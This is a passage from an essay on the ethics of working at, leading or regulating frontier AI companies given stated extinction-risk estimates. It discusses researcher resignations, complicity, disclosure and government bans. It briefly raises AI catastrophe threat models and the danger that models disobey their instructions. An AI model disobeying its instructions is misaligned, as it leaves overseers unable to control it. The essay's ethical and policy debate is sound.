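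Governments can force a company to withdraw a frontier model at short notice. In June 2026 the White House used national security authority to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline worldwide, according to The Next Web. However, withdrawing a product is easier to verify than stopping research, and if only staff can use the dangerous system, there may be no product to withdraw.

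### No company has named a maximum risk

No frontier company appears to have published the highest probability of extinction it would accept. Their policies instead set thresholds for abilities, such as helping to build a weapon or greatly speeding up AI research. They have a good reason for this, since a company can test for an ability but not for a probability of extinction. However, these thresholds don't limit how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

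The leaders' own statements don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Sam Altman has said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, which would set the limit at zero and rule out building frontier AI, because any honest estimate of the risk is above zero. Amodei says that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". That phrase fits a risk of 1 in 10 million, but an optimist might also use it for 1 in 100.

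A company that can't measure the risk could still promise not to train a more capable model while the median of its safety researchers' anonymous risk estimates is above a stated figure. If Hubinger's colleagues share his view, even a limit of 2 percent would require Anthropic to stop training more capable models now.

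## Judge leaders, employees and governments separately

A chief executive who puts the extinction risk at 10 percent can order a pause. An employee who agrees with her can only argue for one or resign, while a government can stop every company in the country. They also have different things to gain if the work continues, so the same belief about the danger can count much more heavily against one of them than another.

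The kind of work an employee does also matters. *Capability research* makes models more able, and *safety research* makes them easier to understand, control or align.

| Who | Power to stop the work | Likely effect of withdrawing alone | What they gain if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can halt one company, if its board agrees | Rivals continue with one competitor fewer | Wealth and influence |
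| Capability researcher | Can withhold only their own labour | Slightly slower progress until somebody replaces them | Salary and shares |
| Safety researcher | Can withhold only their own labour | Less safety work, and less credibility for the company | Salary and shares |
| National government | Can halt every company in its territory | Foreign companies continue | Tax revenue, economic and military power |

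### Coxon quit, and colleagues who agreed with him stayed

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces them. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he accused them of different failings. He said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes but thought they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would do it responsibly. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office chat).

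His requests were milder than his accusations. He urged researchers at the companies to consider calling for "different conditions", and wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In a Time interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that at a minimum he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement.

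Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon gave no proof and no specific examples that regulators could act on. That is largely true. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. His main charge, however, was against the race itself, which is public. He was also well placed to report what his colleagues believed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees on that point in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), although he calls the extinction scenario an absurd fantasy.

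Coxon gave up a lot of money to leave Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left after four months, and his shares would have vested after six. He still has a financial stake in the industry because he owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he is right about the risk.

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of over 10 percent, but said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. He also said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan. Neither announced he was leaving.

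Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, had left two weeks earlier to join the evaluators at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he vouches for the sincerity of Hubinger, his former manager, who has worked on these problems for almost a decade. Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

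The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, argues that Coxon's thread spread so far because insiders "turned a resignation into a disclosure". That is plausible, and it makes it harder to advise employees simply to stay or leave. Coxon started the conversation by leaving, but Hubinger's confirmation was powerful because he still worked there.

### Whether someone who believes the figure may carry on

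Newport finds it outrageous that Anthropic's staff can state such a risk and go back to work. He describes them as saying that they are building what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction, probably can't prevent its accidental release, and have "no interest in stopping".

In most professions Newport would obviously be right. A structural engineer who thought a bridge had a 10 percent chance of collapsing would have to stop building it and warn the public, however careful her calculations were. But Hubinger did warn the public, and his job is more like that of an engineer who reinforces a bridge that other people insist on opening. That engineer might reasonably stay in her job. Newport's last charge is also inaccurate, since neither Hubinger nor Marks declared that he had no interest in stopping, and neither can stop Anthropic.

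The objection is much stronger against executives, who decide whether the work goes ahead. Newport says the most dangerous systems are AI agents that run for days with hacking tools and little or no supervision, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on them at almost no cost to their projected revenue. If that is true, their executives have a poor excuse for continuing that work. However, Newport doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent, so his remedy would reduce hacking incidents but might not prevent the catastrophe Hubinger expects. Someone who shares Hubinger's fear would have to stop much more of the work.

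### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) defends the decision while conceding nearly everything a critic of the company would want him to.

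He thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in doing so. In his view, nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He doesn't think medical or economic benefits currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else would build it anyway.

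Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most advanced models, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation, and he expects Anthropic to do these things more readily than its rivals. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it, but admits he is "less sure than I'd like to be". In his footnotes he adds that anyone who imagines a world without Anthropic must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead, and that nobody should rely on the company to do good things that would cripple it commercially.

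Carlsmith also argues that a person can do good inside a harmful institution. He starts from the assumption that a new employee strengthens whatever the institution already does, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. A particular job may be an exception, though people have to allow for bias when they decide that theirs is. He recognises that even an exception leaves open whether a person may take part in a harmful project at all, however good the results. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, including Hubinger, are right to be there.

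Carlsmith's own job is not an especially clear exception. He acknowledges the argument that better instructions would not fix most of the danger, because it comes from models that disobey their instructions. He thinks the work is still worth trying, partly because even an obedient model could cause a catastrophe if people specified its goals badly.

Carlsmith's position is more consistent than one reader, Greg Colbourn, suggested when he commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Carlsmith can believe that nobody should be building superintelligence and also that, since people are, he can make the result less bad. But every worried researcher can reason the same way. If a thousand of them each decide that their own job is the exception, Anthropic gains a thousand talented employees and a reputation for conscience. Carlsmith raises a version of this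 worry himself, that too many safety researchers already work there, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet".

His precautions are a useful model for anyone who stays. Before he started, he secured the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his own work there. He says losing the ability to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. He also plans to live so that he could comfortably afford to quit and see his shares lose value. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. He thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, but he doesn't say under what conditions, a question one reader asked him.

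### Bengio's call to leave

In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio said the ball was "in policymakers' hands" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). By October 8 he no longer expected governments to regulate AI adequately in time, and he appealed to the companies' staff. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He rejects the claim that the United States must beat China, or that one American company must beat another, because none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

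Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons" to stay, chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources, and he declines to condemn those who stay. His most persuasive evidence is that for years, he writes, he dismissed colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. If someone of his ability could deceive himself in a university, an employee with valuable shares should be suspicious of her own reasons for staying.

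He isn't a neutral adviser, because he wants people to work on safer AI at places like LawZero, the non-profit he founded. LawZero has no shareholders, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. It helps his argument, because it gives safety researchers a way to leave a frontier company without abandoning the field. Benton did this by moving to METR. But neither organisation can promise the access to unreleased models that a frontier company's employees have.

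A more serious difficulty is that Bengio's appeal will mostly persuade people who already care about safety. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom work on safety. If half the safety staff and 5 percent of the others leave, the share working on safety falls from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. The company would shrink slightly and probably become more reckless. The appeal would do more good if it persuaded capability researchers, the group Coxon tried to persuade.

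#### Complicity

An employee may be *complicit*, knowingly contributing to a wrong that other people are mainly responsible for, even if her leaving would change nothing. Her share of the blame depends on how much she helps, what she knows and how easily she could refuse. Safety researchers at frontier companies know more about the danger than almost anyone, and most could find other work, so their defence has to be that their work reduces the harm.

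Part of that contribution is credibility. Employing a respected safety researcher makes customers, regulators and recruits more willing to trust the company, even if she doesn't trust it herself. Carlsmith published his reservations partly for this reason. Hubinger's reply to Coxon also made it harder for Anthropic to use his presence as reassurance. An employee who shares their fears but keeps quiet adds to the company's credibility without correcting the impression that she trusts it.

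### The difference between safety and capability work

Coxon's case is simpler than Hubinger's because Coxon worked on *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. This is capability research, so he was helping to create the thing he feared. When Time asked whether he regretted it, he said "Definitely".

Much safety work is harder to classify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model easier to sell, which pays for the next one. Some invented figures show how easily the benefit could disappear. Suppose a researcher's method cuts the extinction risk from 10 percent to 9.99 percent, saving 800,000 lives in expectation. Suppose also that a year's delay would cut the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, so that each day lost adds

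1 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.0027 percentage points.

If the method also brings superintelligence four days closer, it adds about 0.011 points of risk and removes only 0.01, so the researcher has made extinction slightly more likely.

Under the same assumptions, a capability researcher causes about 220,000 expected deaths for each day they speed up the arrival of superintelligence, more than the roughly 170,000 that getting it a day sooner could prevent. To defend hurrying, the researcher has to believe that more time would do little to reduce the risk.

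A capability researcher can still argue that he does little harm by staying if an equally good replacement is available. The same argument implies that a safety researcher who is as easy to replace does little good by staying. Safety researchers have a better case for staying when their skills are rare or when the company would otherwise leave the post empty.

Some safety staff may be hoping to matter most at the end, when a careful company with a lead could pause and focus on alignment. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) says Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to allow a pause of less than a month. A pause that short does not justify a researcher's accepting years of capability progress to get it.

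### What leaders owe the people they put at risk

Executives can't say they are powerless as easily as their staff can. Investors might replace a chief executive who stopped building frontier AI, but Anthropic's structure gives Amodei some protection. According to a note under Carlsmith's essay, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the company's five board seats as of November 2024, so investors alone could not have fired him. A large enough majority of voting shareholders might have been able to change the trust first.

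#### Disclosure

Leaders should tell the public plainly what they believe. In September the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Viewers deserved to know whether he had lowered his estimate or didn't consider 25 percent high.

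The companies have stronger legal reasons to be frank with investors. Nolan notes that before selling shares they must publish a prospectus that discloses the risks, perhaps including existential ones. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). An investor who dislikes the risks can refuse to buy the shares, but everyone else is exposed regardless. Benton wants companies to tell the public how fast capabilities are improving, how close they are to recursive self-improvement, and what safety incidents and near-misses they have had.

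#### Financial interest

Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion, and Nolan reports that OpenAI is aiming for more than $1 trillion. Profiting from a decision doesn't make it wrong, and people without shares can also be reckless. But a judge who owned part of a company in her case would have to step aside, even if she was sure she could be fair. Executives who think they are risking everyone's lives have at least as much reason to let someone without shares decide whether the next model is safe enough.

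#### Efforts to be bound by law

Soares says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology on the grounds that you will do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to "*change the circumstances*". That is a fair demand of anyone who relies on the race defence.

By this standard Amodei has a mixed record. Unlike the rest of the industry, he has called for mandatory government vetting of frontier systems before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But support for regulation in general can conceal a weak proposal. Mowshowitz concluded that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

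Amodei also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Paddo points out that they agree about the danger but differ over the remedy. Coxon thinks a temporary ban may be necessary, while Amodei's plan for pacing doesn't halt training. An executive may have good reasons to oppose a ban, but he can't then blame the lack of one for his decision to keep building.

### Whether governments do wrong by permitting it

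Stuart Russell called it a dereliction of duty for governments to let companies play Russian roulette with the public. A police officer who does nothing while a man aims a revolver at a stranger has done wrong, but the officer's failure doesn't make the gunman any less guilty. Likewise, an executive can't shift her responsibility to the government that failed to stop her.

Governments have less excuse than companies in one important respect, because the United States can stop both Anthropic and OpenAI, while Anthropic can't make OpenAI stop. A government also bears some responsibility for the race if it leaves racing legal while its competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down.

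Governments also can't easily claim they weren't warned. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Altman and Amodei addressed the council too. A government may reasonably doubt the estimates, but it would then have a duty to investigate them.

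#### The case against a ban

The police officer can save the stranger without harming anyone else, whereas a ban on frontier AI could delay cures for people who are already dying. A ban in one country might also just move the work elsewhere. International control could solve that problem, but Bengio cites a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year because neither it nor the Soviet Union would leave the arms race first. Carlsmith supports global restraint but warns that it could increase the danger of extreme concentrations of power.

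Sceptics also object to the premise. Marcus thinks the constant focus on doomsday has made it harder to deal with the harms AI already causes. If he is right, a ban would mean giving up useful technology to prevent something that would not have happened anyway.

These are strong arguments against a permanent ban, or an indefinite ban by a single country. They are much weaker against a temporary halt that several countries can verify, and weaker still against intermediate measures. Benton thinks that merely keeping AI progress from accelerating could be a win. A government could also require companies to report incidents, admit inspectors and obtain permission before training a more capable model. In October, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio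 join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A government that rejects a ban still has to explain why it won't take these measures.

Voters have not yet decided whether their governments should accept the risk of extinction from AI. The Inquirer reported that AI had become a central issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, but largely because of electricity bills and jobs. A politician who won on those issues has no mandate to accept a 10 percent risk of extinction on the public's behalf.
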